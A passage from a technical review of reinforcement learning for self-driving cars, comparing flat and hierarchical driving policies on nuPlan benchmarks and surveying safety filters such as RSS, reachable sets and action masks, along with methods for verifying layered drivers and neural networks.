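The flat policy leads on both tests, but the table does not isolate the effect of using a flat policy. TerraZero was trained with construction zones and jaywalkers, so InterPlan's scenes resemble its training. Wu and colleagues attribute the result to the training scenarios. The two PPO rows come from a single study, in which adding the rule-based planner raised the score by only about one point, too little to mean much over 80 scenarios.

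On a larger InterPlan set of 335 scenarios, TerraZero scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions but only 67.1 for route progress. Even at this scale, the flat policy's main weakness is making progress through difficult scenes, a milder form of the passive driving seen in small flat agents.

### DriveZero: worlds rebuilt from recordings

Xiaomi's *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a "teacher" policy in worlds rebuilt from 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes. By default the policy controls only the ego vehicle. IDM drives the surrounding cars in half of the worlds and the recording replays them in the other half, with a few cars that brake without warning. In a rebuilt world, unlike an invented one, a car that enters the recording late could appear on top of the ego vehicle once it has left the human driver's path. The program therefore adds late arrivals only if the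 ego vehicle is within 5 metres of the human's position and about 20 degrees of the human's heading, so a policy that departs from the human's driving meets less new traffic.

The teacher learned with PPO from random starting weights. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \begin{cases} h & \text{if the car has just crashed or left the road,} \\ g + \dfrac{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_6}{110} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

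The penalty $h$ is −1 for a collision and −2, adjusted for speed, for leaving the road, and either event ends the run. The bonus $g$ is 0.5, given once, when the car first reaches its goal. The six scores $q_1$ to $q_6$, each between 0 and 1, cover crossing lanes, distance from the centre line, distance from the kerb, comfort, time to collision and speeding. Because they are multiplied, a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another, and six scores of 0.9 give 0.53. A run lasts at most 110 steps, or 22 seconds, and the collision penalty is as large as the total reward these scores give for a full run of perfect driving.

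Training took 21 hours on 96 GPUs. The published settings imply about 52 billion steps, or 330 years of driving, roughly a twentieth of GIGAFLOW's total. The table averages the scores over nuPlan's three usual test sets (val14, a set of hard scenarios and a random set).

| Planner | Recorded traffic | IDM traffic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the human log | 91.2 | 75.0 | 83.1 |
| PDM-Closed | 82.7 | 86.3 | 84.5 |
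| DriveZero's teacher | 93.2 | 92.8 | 93.01 |
| DriveZero's teacher with search | 94.2 | 92.9 | 93.57 |

The teacher's mean of 93.57 is more than ten points above the human log's, but most of that margin comes from IDM traffic, where the replayed human can't respond to cars that no longer move as they did in the recording. In recorded traffic, the margin is 3 points with search and 2 without it.

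The score also rewards some unlawful driving. In a separate experiment, the Xiaomi team added a penalty for running red lights. The violation rate fell from 3.88 to 2.03 per cent, but all the nuPlan scores dropped by 1.2 to 3.1 points.

Self-play made no consistent difference on nuPlan. The best self-play version averaged 93.11, although it trained for twice as many updates. The team suggests that natural interaction is not rewarded in IDM traffic, and it uses self-play for its real vehicles. A small fleet has driven with a self-play policy in real traffic, including on a crowded city street, but the team reports no accident or intervention figures.

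The teacher needs exact positions, so the team trained a second network to copy its paths from camera images. This student proposes 64 paths of four seconds each, and a learned scorer selects one. It matched the human driver's NAVSIM score of 94.8, and reached 95.3 with extra simulated training scenes. Training on the teacher's paths alone gave a slightly lower score than training on human ones (93.6 against 93.9). The score rose to 94.4 when the team added paths the teacher drove towards other goals in the same scenes, which recordings of human driving can't provide.

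### How flat the systems are

| | GIGAFLOW | TerraZero | DriveZero's teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| New command every | 0.3 s in training | 0.1 s | 0.2 s |
| Output | one of 12 pairs of jerks | jerk command from a list | any jerk and steering rate within limits |
| Route information | final goal, up to three waypoints, distances to the next goal on the map | one goal point | two points on the route |
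| Tracker on nuPlan | yes, follows a short predicted path | yes | commands go directly to the vehicle model |
| Search while driving | none | none | optional |

All three are flat in the sense used here, because no upper level chooses a manoeuvre that directs a lower level for several steps. The tracker on nuPlan is a standard feedback controller that the benchmark also supplies to the other planners, so it gives TerraZero no advantage over them. GIGAFLOW and TerraZero both control the simulated car without a tracker during training.

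The search in DriveZero's teacher doesn't make it hierarchical either, because it commits the car to only one command at a time. The program samples up to 63 alternatives to the policy's preferred command and simulates each for five steps, with the policy choosing the later commands. It then adds the critic's estimate of what follows. It replaces the preferred command only if an alternative is better by a set margin, much like the hysteresis that stops a hierarchical agent from switching options too readily. The flat policy alone scored 93.01, and search added 0.56 points.

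The route information is a more important qualification. DriveZero's teacher steers towards two points on the route, about 6 and 12 seconds ahead at the present speed. This is much like a goal-conditioned lower level, except that a simple formula places the points without accounting for traffic and moves them at every step. When the team retrained the policy with only the nearer point, its mean score stayed within 0.3 of the standard design's, but with only the farther one it fell by 2.7. Robots that learned from recordings also benefited from nearby targets.

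DriveZero's policy never copies human steering, but its training goals come from places that the human driver later reached, so they can reveal choices such as a lane change. TerraZero depends less on such hints because it places goals at random along the road network and hides them from 30 per cent of its vehicles, which must still drive sensibly.

### What cheap experience can replace

These results show that an agent can drive well in simulation without temporal abstraction, provided that experience takes little compute to generate. GIGAFLOW's policy merges, makes unprotected turns and reroutes around an obstruction 156 metres ahead, although it chooses only a jerk at each step. This fits the theoretical point that a flat policy can represent such behaviour. It also suggests that flat agents trained on less experience fail because they don't find this behaviour during training, as the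 exploration explanation predicts.

Training at large scale has not entirely removed the difficulty of learning from distant rewards. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights to ten seconds in training because, with discounting, a long wait can make running the light worthwhile. They report that the policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks, but they had to shorten the problem for a flat learner, much as an option does in a hierarchical policy.

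The order of the leading systems means little. On val14 in reactive mode, GIGAFLOW scored 93.8, TerraZero 94.19 and DriveZero's teacher 94.25 without search. CaRL, another flat planner trained with reinforcement learning, scores 90.6 in TerraZero's comparison and 93.1 in DriveZero's. That 2.5-point difference is larger than any gap between the three leaders.

### Small budgets, readable decisions and a missing experiment

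Simulators that render detailed images, such as CARLA, are too slow for training at this scale. Wu and colleagues put their speed at tens of frames a second. At 50 frames a second, one copy would take 33 years to produce DriveZero's 52 billion steps. The usual solution, which DriveZero uses, is to train a teacher on exact positions and have a camera-based student copy it. *OPTED* (2026) describes a similar system, tested with AlpaSim's measures. According to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), earlier self-play results in driving were limited to policies that received positions and road layouts as lists of numbers. That project trains on simple rendered images instead, but its policy also copies a teacher to reduce the data needed.

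Hierarchy may therefore still help where experience is hard to collect, but results from the large systems don't show how much experience a flat agent needs. GIGAFLOW's cars were still crashing after 100 million steps, 250 times as many decisions as the Ford agent made before its reward levelled off. But GIGAFLOW simulates about 2.6 million road users at once, so 100 million steps is about 11 seconds of driving for each. Its designers deliberately use more data to reduce computing time. A flat agent tuned for small amounts of data might learn to merge in far fewer steps, though the Ford agent had an easier task and a built-in steering controller.

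Large flat policies are also harder to interpret than agents that choose named options, because a log of GIGAFLOW's choices is only a list of jerk values. Its developers removed surrounding vehicles one at a time and measured how much the policy's choices changed. This shows which cars influence a decision, but not which manoeuvre the policy is carrying out. DriveZero's critic makes a separate prediction for each part of the reward, so an engineer can see whether a low value comes from an expected crash or from poor comfort. Neither method provides a named decision that an engineer could block or check before the car acts, and verifying a network with millions of parameters is also a problem.

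The most useful evidence would come from a hierarchical agent trained at the same scale. TerraZero and DriveZero compare their agents with other planners, including rule-based ones, language models and learned policies, but none is a two-level agent trained by reinforcement learning on billions of steps. A team with one of these simulators could add an upper level that picks a lane and a target speed once a second, keep the reward, traffic and computing time the same, and compare the two agents after 100 million, 1 billion and 50 billion steps. If the hierarchical agent led only at the first checkpoints, its advantage would be faster learning. A lead that lasted to the end would mean that the upper level provides a benefit the flat policy can't gain from more experience. At DriveZero's scale, one training run would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, and each agent would need several runs.

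## Safety filters at each level

GIGAFLOW learned to avoid collisions from a penalty in its reward, over more than a trillion steps. Designers who can't generate that much experience usually add a safety filter, a rule outside the learned policy that removes or corrects unsafe actions. The Ford agent, De Cooman and Suykens's options, and the full version of Jin and colleagues' agent all have one. Some of the flat agents in published comparisons don't, so readers can easily credit the hierarchy with safety that the filter provides.

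### Why a crash penalty is hard to learn from

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, use overtaking to illustrate the difficulty of preventing accidents through the reward. An episode without an accident has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the car overtakes. An accident has a return of $-r$ and happens with probability $p$, which lowers the expected return by $pr$. If $pr$ is far below 1, an agent can gain more by overtaking recklessly than it loses from the extra crashes. To keep the accident probability below $p$, the designer must make $r$ much larger than $1/p$.

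A penalty that large makes the return extremely noisy. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that its variance is at least

$$pr^2 - (pr + 1 - p)^2 \approx pr^2.$$

With an accident probability of one in a million and a penalty of a million, $pr^2$ is a million and the subtracted term is about 4. The standard deviation is then about 1,000, although every accident-free episode earns between −1 and 1. Estimating the expected return with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 100 million overtakings. The agent would average a million overtakings before its first crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a stricter example, one accident in a billion. They add that subtracting a baseline from the return, the usual way to reduce noise, doesn't solve the problem because the baseline is just as hard to estimate.

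A small crash penalty avoids the noise of a large one but gives the agent little incentive to improve. Jin and colleagues penalise a crash by 10, which lowers the average return of an agent that crashes once in 1,000 episodes by only 0.01, from a total of about 89. Designers can also penalise near misses, such as following too closely. These are much more common than crashes, so the agent has more to learn from, but the penalties still only discourage crashes.

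Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues removed crash avoidance from the learned part of the system. Their upper level learns to output "desires": a target speed, a sideways position in steps of half a lane, and a label for each nearby vehicle that tells the planner to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear. A non-learned planner finds the path over the next second that best fits these desires. Hard constraints forbid any path that leaves the road or comes close to another vehicle's predicted position at about the same time.

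The researchers also arranged the decisions as options to reduce noise in the learning signal, which grows with the number of steps. A difficult merge takes about 250 steps, and deciding once a second cuts that number to about a tenth. The constraints deal with rare crashes and the hierarchy with long sequences, and a designer can use either without the other. The researchers demonstrated the whole system on a simulated merge, using proprietary software, and did not compare it with other methods.

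### Testing whether a gap is safe

A filter needs a test that separates safe actions from unsafe ones. De Cooman and Suykens use a braking criterion:

$$\min\left(\Delta x,\; \Delta x + \frac{v_L^2}{2b} - \frac{v_F^2}{2b}\right) > \Delta x_{\text{safe}}.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the gap between two cars, $v_L$ and $v_F$ are the speeds of the leading and following car, $b$ is the maximum braking rate of both, and $\Delta x_{\text{safe}}$ is a margin. A car at speed $v$ needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop, so the second expression in the brackets is the gap that remains after both cars have braked to a stop. The first expression matters when the leader is faster.

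If the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s behind a car at 25 m/s, and both can brake at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 56 metres to stop and the leader needs 39. The gap must exceed 17 metres plus the margin. The formula uses the same braking rate for both cars and leaves out reaction time. If a heavy load limits the ego vehicle's braking to 6 m/s², it needs 75 metres to stop, and the gap must exceed 36 metres plus the margin. Half a second of reaction time adds another 15 metres.

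Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) includes these differences. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed it at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = v_F\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_F + \rho a)^2}{2b_F} - \frac{v_L^2}{2b_L},$$

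or zero if this is negative. The following car may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_F$ or harder. The leader brakes at $b_L$ at most. The table shows how each assumption changes the required gap at the same speeds, 30 and 25 m/s, before any extra margin. Each row keeps the changes of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² and respond at once | 17 m |
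| The ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s² | 36 m |
| The ego vehicle takes half a second to respond | 51 m |
| It may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that half second | 56 m |
| The leader may stop instantly | 95 m |

When the gap falls below $d_{\min}$, RSS requires the following car to brake at $b_F$ or harder after its reaction time, until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the car ahead, provided the car ahead doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_L$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each logical step, to repeat the proof for motion along the road.

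RSS also has rules for cutting in, right of way and poor visibility. It aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident, but it can't prevent every accident, because other drivers can still hit a car they have boxed in on a motorway. The program can check each nearby vehicle separately and then apply the strictest limit on acceleration, so it needs little computation.

The chosen values determine how cautious the car is. With the values in the table's fourth row, a car following another at the same speed of 30 m/s needs a gap of 39 metres, or 1.3 seconds, which is less than the 1.5 seconds typical of an IDM driver. Assuming that the leader can stop instantly would protect against almost anything it might do, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that traffic could not then flow normally. They want regulators to set the values.

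### Predicting every movement other drivers may make

A test based on braking in the same lane can miss a car that moves in from the side. A reachable-set filter instead calculates every position each surrounding vehicle could occupy at each moment in the near future. An action is safe if the ego vehicle's planned path avoids those positions and ends in a state from which it can stay safe, for example with enough room to brake behind the car ahead.

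The set of positions another car could reach grows quickly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis* (Wang and Althoff) assumes that a car can accelerate at up to 11.5 m/s² in any direction. The car could then be up to 5.75 metres from its expected position after one second and up to 23 metres after two. Sets this large would block every lane of a busy motorway, so the program also applies traffic rules. For example, it assumes that other drivers don't reverse and that certain vehicles keep a safe distance from the ego vehicle. If a driver breaks an assumption, the program relaxes or drops it.

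In one of Wang and Althoff's examples, a test that considered only hard braking by the cars ahead failed to predict another car's lane change one second later, while the reachable set included it. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) extends the sets to road users that might be hidden from the ego vehicle behind an obstacle.

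The guarantee covers "legal safety", meaning that the ego vehicle does not cause a collision as long as the others obey traffic law. It also depends on the physical limits in the model. If real cars can brake or accelerate harder than the model allows, the sets are too small and the guarantee fails. If the limits are too generous, the filter blocks safe actions.

Wang and Althoff's tests show how cautious such a filter can be. They placed the ego vehicle in 2,816 situations from the highD motorway recordings, each time in the position of a human-driven car. In 16.5 per cent of them, the filter could not find a safe speed plan at the start. Some of the human drivers may have been following too closely, but the filter also rules out some safe states because it simplifies the shape of the safe region to save computing time. Wang and Althoff excluded the situations without a safe plan from training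 and testing, so their later results leave out the cases in which the filter was least useful. The filter took an average of 473 milliseconds per plan, longer than the 400 milliseconds between plans, though they expect faster code to reduce this.

### Filters on the choice of manoeuvre

At the high level, the usual filter is an action mask, which removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) describes a mask based on probabilities. Before training, a program uses a model of the traffic to calculate how likely each action is to lead safely to the goal. The agent may choose only actions whose probability is above a threshold, and if there are none, it takes the one with the highest probability. The mask's guarantee is weaker than that of a reachable set because it allows some risk, and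 it holds only if the model of other road users is accurate.

The mask also has to apply during learning. If a deep Q-network includes forbidden actions when selecting the best next action, its value estimates can depend on a manoeuvre the agent will never be allowed to perform. De Cooman and Suykens therefore leave unavailable options out of the update.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) use reachable sets to mask unsafe choices for a high-level agent. The agent can change left, change right or continue in its lane. For each choice, a planner generates paths of up to 2.7 seconds, adds full braking at the end and checks them against the reachable sets. If no choice is safe, a cruise controller with a proven safe following distance takes over. The researchers trained PPO agents with and without the mask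 on highD recordings, then tested each agent both ways. The table gives the results for a network with built-in memory.

| Training | Testing | Caused a collision | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| without mask | without mask | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| without mask | with mask | 0% | about 87% |
| with mask | with mask | 0% | 87.5% |
| with mask | without mask | 23% | 25% lower than for agents trained without mask |

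The mask prevented all collisions that the ego vehicle would have caused, but it also kept the agent from reaching its goal in about 8 per cent of the scenes. The loss was larger for a network without memory, whose rate of reaching the goal fell from 97.1 to 75.4 per cent. The last row shows that the agent itself had not learned to drive safely. Because the mask removed dangerous actions during training, the agent never learned their consequences.

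Krasowski and colleagues found that the masked agents needed one million training steps and the unmasked ones three million. But each masked step took about 49 times as long, because the program had to plan and check paths for every choice, so training took 16 times as long. An agent can also train in simulation without the mask and use the mask only on the road, as in the second row. The scenes lasted only about 12 seconds. The other cars repeated their recorded movements, so the tests did not measure how drivers would react to the more cautious car.

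In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff extend the method to junctions. Their agent has 63 regular choices, which combine lanes, directions and accelerations. A safety filter allows a choice only if the car can follow it with an emergency manoeuvre, either full braking or accelerating out of the junction and then braking. If no new choice is safe, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre attached to the previous one. The agent caused no collisions, and the check on lane changes helped it reach its goal more often than an unfiltered agent.

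Designers can also build the filter into an option's start and end conditions, as De Cooman and Suykens do. To predict whether the braking criterion will hold at the end of a lane change, their program moves the ego vehicle to its target at once and leaves everything else unchanged. If a car in the left lane is 40 metres behind and travelling at 35 m/s while the ego vehicle does 30 m/s, the criterion requires a gap of 20 metres, so the lane change starts. If neither car changes speed, the gap falls below 20 metres after about four seconds, when the ego vehicle has almost finished a five-second lane change. Predicting the 15-metre gap after five seconds would have prevented the lane change. They suggest that a learned model of the traffic could improve these predictions.

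### Filters on speed and steering

A high-level mask can leave part of the driving unchecked. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an agent whose mask applies traffic rules to lane changes but not to its continuous speed choices. A mask also depends on the lower level performing the manoeuvre as predicted. Krasowski, Wang and Althoff assume that a lane change takes two seconds, so if a controller took five, the check would cover less than half of the manoeuvre.

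A low-level filter checks the commands themselves. De Cooman and Suykens use the braking criterion to calculate the highest and lowest safe change of speed and sideways position at every step. The filter clips any command outside these bounds to the nearest one. For their hybrid agent's learned speed control, they instead rescale the network's output so that −1 always corresponds to the lowest safe value and 1 to the highest. With clipping, many different outputs would produce the same command, so the agent could not learn which was better.

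Wang and Althoff's filter corrects a whole path. Their policy proposes accelerations and steering changes for the next two seconds, and an optimisation program finds the commands closest to these that keep the car out of the reachable sets. If no such commands exist, the car follows its last safe plan. When that plan ends, the car brakes fully or, if the danger is from behind, accelerates fully.

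A simpler filter replaces an unsafe command with one from a conservative controller, whatever the agent proposed. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared replacement, correction to the nearest safe action and masking on two simulated tasks outside driving, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe, and replacement gave the best average performance over five learning algorithms. Penalising the agent each time the filter stepped in improved that performance further. The Ford agent's stored rejections serve the same purpose as this penalty. Without such a signal, an upper level might keep choosing lane changes that the lower level never carries out.

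### The same filter on a flat agent

Wang and Althoff's agent has one learned policy and no upper level that chooses manoeuvres. With the filter, it never caused a collision or left the road during training. It also learned faster than the unfiltered agent, which almost always crashed or drove off the road in the first third of its training. When the researchers replaced the policy with random commands, the filtered car still caused no collisions, but it reached its goal in only 24 per cent of the situations. Another 12 per cent ended when a recorded vehicle, which could not react, hit the car.

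*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) reports a similar comparison using a mask. An agent that chose at random among the allowed actions appears to have collided no more often than the trained one, with a figure of 0.00 for both in all three sets of results. In both studies, the filter provided the safety, and learning improved the driving within the limits the filter set.

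Of the two driving comparisons described most fully, only De Cooman and Suykens's uses the same safety filter for the flat and hierarchical agents. The collision rates that Jin and colleagues report therefore don't isolate the hierarchy's effect on safety. A fair test would also count how often the filter intervenes for each agent.

Hierarchy can still make a filter easier to build. A program can check every item on a short list of manoeuvres, whereas Wang and Althoff had to simplify the vehicle's equations of motion to find the closest safe command quickly. But a manoeuvre the car can't abandon needs a safety check for its whole duration. By the numbers above, before traffic rules reduce it, another car's reachable set extends 23 metres from its expected position after two seconds and 144 metres after five. An agent that commits to long manoeuvres must therefore either leave much larger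 gaps or be able to break off safely.

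## Verifying a layered driver before it is used

Verification is meant to show, before the car is driven, that the agent will behave safely in every situation within a defined range, whereas a safety filter checks each decision during driving. Supporters of layered agents often cite easier verification as a reason for the design. De Cooman and Suykens argue that options with built-in limits make driving safe by design, and that engineers can base these options on cruise control and lane assistance, which many drivers already trust. Gangopadhyay, Soora and Dasgupta (2021), in *Hierarchical Program-Triggered Reinforcement Learning Agents For Automated Driving*, argue that a layered design moves the work of verification from the neural networks to the program that chooses among them.

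A flat policy has no natural points at which to divide verification. To verify a 22-second overtake, an engineer has to follow about 220 consecutive commands, each of which changes the situation for the next. With a layered agent, the engineer can check one manoeuvre at a time and then check that the manoeuvres fit together.

### A contract for each manoeuvre

For each manoeuvre, the engineer writes down the permitted starts, the guaranteed end and a time limit. Together these form a contract that the car must reach the guaranteed end within the limit from any permitted start. The table gives contracts for overtaking the truck driving at 80 km/h. The car travels at a steady 110 to 120 km/h, and each lane change takes between five and eight seconds.

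| Manoeuvre | Permitted starts | Guaranteed end | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | right lane, 100 to 150 m behind the truck | left lane, 10 to 110 m behind it | 8 s |
| Pass | left lane, 0 to 120 m behind | left lane, 40 to 60 m ahead | 20 s |
| Move back | left lane, 35 to 70 m ahead | right lane, at least 75 m ahead | 8 s |

Every end of the pull-out is a permitted start for the pass, and every end of the pass is a permitted start for moving back. Suppose each manoeuvre fulfils its contract with probability at least 0.999 from every permitted start. The whole overtaking then succeeds with probability at least

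$$0.999^3 \approx 0.997.$$

This calculation does not require the failures to be independent, because the figure of 0.999 applies to the worst permitted start and so holds however the previous manoeuvre ended. But the contract must cover everything that affects what happens next. If it omits a driver in the left lane who is about to accelerate, the 0.999 may not hold.

Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023) prove the general result in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*. They require that, for any two manoeuvres, either all or none of the first's end states are permitted starting states for the second. They then build a small model in which each manoeuvre succeeds with a stated probability and otherwise fails. If each manoeuvre's real probability of success is at least the stated one, the real system is at least as likely to complete its task as the model predicts.

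Small failure rates add up on a long journey. If each of 100 manoeuvres has a success rate of 0.999, the limit on the success rate for the whole journey falls to about 0.90. The cars in the German drone recordings changed lanes about once every eight kilometres. At that rate, an American driver would change lanes roughly 100,000 times in the 829,000 kilometres between police-reported crashes. If every failed lane change led to a crash, a skill with a success rate of 0.999 would cause about 100 crashes over that distance.

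### Where the chain breaks

The argument fails if a manoeuvre ends in a state from which the next one is not permitted to start. Suppose engineers retrain the pull-out to be gentler, and it now takes ten seconds. A car that starts 100 metres behind the truck draws level with it after nine seconds, before the lane change is complete. The contract for passing has not changed, but the car no longer reaches a state that it covers.

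Interrupting a manoeuvre causes the same problem. If the car abandons an eight-second pull-out after three seconds, it is about 67 metres behind the truck and a metre out of its lane. None of the three contracts allows a manoeuvre to start from that state. The engineers need a fourth manoeuvre, "return to lane", whose permitted starts include every state that the pull-out can pass through. An agent that can interrupt its manoeuvres drives more safely, as the braking example showed, but the engineers have to check many more states.

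Other drivers can break the assumptions behind a contract. Suppose this happens in one lane change in 500, and half of those lane changes fail. This adds about 0.001 to the failure rate, so the success rate of a lane change falls to 0.998 and that of the whole overtaking manoeuvre to 0.994. The proof is still correct, but it only covers traffic in which other drivers behave as the contract assumes.

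The contract also refers to the car's true position, while the program has only an estimate. If the measured gap can be wrong by ten metres, the program needs a reading of at least 110 metres to be sure of a true gap of 100. Such margins handle small errors, but not a motorcycle that the sensors miss altogether. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism detects when a manoeuvre has reached its end.

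The layered design has a clear advantage when engineers retrain part of the driver. If they retrain the upper level and it still starts manoeuvres only from permitted states, every contract for the lower level remains valid. If they retrain one manoeuvre, they have to recheck its contract and its fit with neighbouring manoeuvres, but not the inner workings of the others. Engineers can't recheck a flat network in parts like this, nor a layered agent that uses one network for all its manoeuvres.

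### Compositional learning in a labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tested their method in a simulated labyrinth with 1,600 possible states, each a position and a heading. Each action had a 10 per cent chance of going wrong. An agent had to reach a goal without touching lava, with a success rate of at least 95 per cent. The researchers divided the task into twelve sections and gave each its own network, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The method trained only the networks needed for its chosen route.

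The method also uses an optimisation program to calculate how reliable each section must be for the whole route to reach 95 per cent. The program first chose the short route past the lava, which required 97 per cent reliability in one of the lava rooms. The network for that room reached only 88 per cent, however long it trained. The program then switched to a longer route through five other sections, each of which needed about 99 per cent reliability ($0.99^5 \approx 0.951$). The trained system met the overall target. A driving team could use the same calculation to decide which manoeuvre to improve, or to choose a route that avoids a difficult junction.

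The layered system needed fewer than 2 million training steps, while a single network needed about 30 million. In a version with continuous movement, where the agent rolled a ball, the layered system needed 450,000 steps, and the single network had not succeeded after more than 13 million. Neary and colleagues point out that this comparison is unfair because only the layered system received the start and end conditions of each section.

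The theorem is proved, but the numbers they put into it are estimates. After training a network, they measured its success rate in 300 runs from randomly chosen permitted starts. Even 300 successes out of 300 would support a success rate of only 99 per cent, by the same calculation as for the 100 test episodes. The theorem also requires the success rate from the worst start, whereas random starts measure the average. A pull-out that always fails from one start in a thousand would average 99.9 per cent success in such a test, but would fail every time if the upper level always called it from that start.

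Failure is also easier to handle in the labyrinth, because the run stops when a section fails. A car that fails to complete a lane change at 120 km/h is still moving, so something has to take over.

### Verifying the program that gives the orders

Gangopadhyay and colleagues replaced the learned upper level with an ordinary computer program. In CARLA, the program follows a planned route and chooses one of five learned skills for each stretch (drive straight, turn left, turn right, change lane left or change lane right). It overrides the active skill if the car is about to break one of five safety rules, which cover red lights, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the distance to vehicles alongside, priority at junctions and the space needed for a lane change.

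They wrote the rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "once the light turns red, the car stays stopped until it changes", and translated them into assertions inside the program. Nagini, a tool that proves properties of Python programs, checked the assertions in 50.71 seconds. One assertion is that if the program has detected a hazard ahead and no lane change is under way, it orders full braking, no throttle and no steering.

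That guarantee covers only the command. Nagini did not check whether full braking stops the car in time, whether the program detects the hazard, or how the neural networks drive when no rule applies. Positions came from CARLA's own sensors and a map of occupied space.

A proof shows only that the program obeys its rules, which may also be poor, so someone still has to judge them. For a normal lane change, the program requires free space equal to the car's length plus two metres in front and behind. At 30 m/s, the car covers two metres in less than a tenth of a second. If the target lane lacks that space, another rule requires the car to remain stationary until the lane is clear, which suits a blocked street but would be dangerous on a motorway.

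Gangopadhyay and colleagues tested the system in ten types of pre-crash situation defined by NHTSA, the US road safety agency, and on longer routes among 120 other vehicles. They report that it can handle these situations but give no collision rates. The proof is still useful because a flat network has no line of code that corresponds to "stop at red".

### Checking a neural network directly

Neural-network verifiers take a trained network, a range of inputs and a claim about the output. They prove that the claim holds for every input in the range, find an input for which it is false, or run out of time.

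A tiny network shows how this works. Let $x$ be a scaled closing speed between 0 and 2, and let the network's preference for braking be

$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x-1).$$

The claim is that $y$ never falls below 0. The simplest method calculates the range of each part separately. The first part lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so $y$ must lie between −1 and 2. This range includes negative numbers, so it doesn't prove the claim. The range is too wide because its lower end combines the lowest value of the first part with the highest value of the second, which no single $x$ produces.

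The program then splits the inputs at $x = 1$. Below 1, the second part is 0 and $y$ lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, the first part is at least 1 and the second at most 1, so $y$ is at least 0. One split was enough to prove the claim, but the number of pieces can grow very fast with more inputs. Halving the range of each of the Ford agent's 27 inputs once would give about 134 million pieces. Modern tools calculate tighter ranges and choose their splits carefully, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

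A yearly competition tests what the tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists the sizes of the networks tested. The table compares some of them with the size of the Ford agent, calculated from its published layers.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Stability check for a drone controller | 275 | 6 |
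| Safety certificates for nine control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 |
| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 |
| Ford highway agent, for comparison | about 14,000 | 27 |
| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 |

The image classifier shows that a network's size isn't the only difficulty. Its verification tools check only whether small changes to one picture, sometimes to a single pixel, can change the answer. Safety certificates, like a driving contract, have to hold across a whole range of states, and their networks are tiny. The Ford network is about as large as ACAS Xu but has more than five times as many inputs. A tool might be able to verify it for a narrow set of traffic situations, but covering all of them would be much harder.

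The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 claims and found counterexamples to another 1,182 in the main part of the competition. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Most tools made few such errors, but a safety argument that uses such a tool depends on the tool being correct. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

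### From one decision to a whole manoeuvre

Most of these tools check a single decision. They can show, for example, that a network never chooses "accelerate" when the truck is less than 40 metres ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that a policy can pass such checks at every step and still reach an unsafe state through small errors that build up over time.

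Checking a whole manoeuvre requires a model of the car and the traffic. The tool starts with a set of possible states, then calculates every command the network might give and every state the car could then reach, repeating this at each step. Each calculated set is slightly too large, and the excess grows. If each step widened the set by an unnecessary 1 per cent, it would be about 1.6 times as wide as necessary after a five-second lane change of 50 steps, and about nine times as wide after a complete overtaking manoeuvre of 220 steps.

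Contracts help here because the analysis can restart from the next manoeuvre's permitted starting states each time a manoeuvre ends. This is the strongest technical argument that a layered driver is easier to verify. Engineers could get the same benefit with a flat driver by marking out intermediate sets of states along its path and proving that it passes through them, but a layered driver already has such sets, and its designers can train each manoeuvre to reach them.

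The approach is still far from use in everyday driving. Marzari and colleagues report that multi-step verification has no standard benchmarks and that most methods assume the behaviour of the surroundings is known. Verifying networks with memory remains an open problem, as does verifying transformers, the type of network behind language models. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists similar obstacles: scale, the limited range of properties that engineers can express, and the lack of accurate models of the surroundings. A language model used as the upper level would therefore be among the hardest components to verify.

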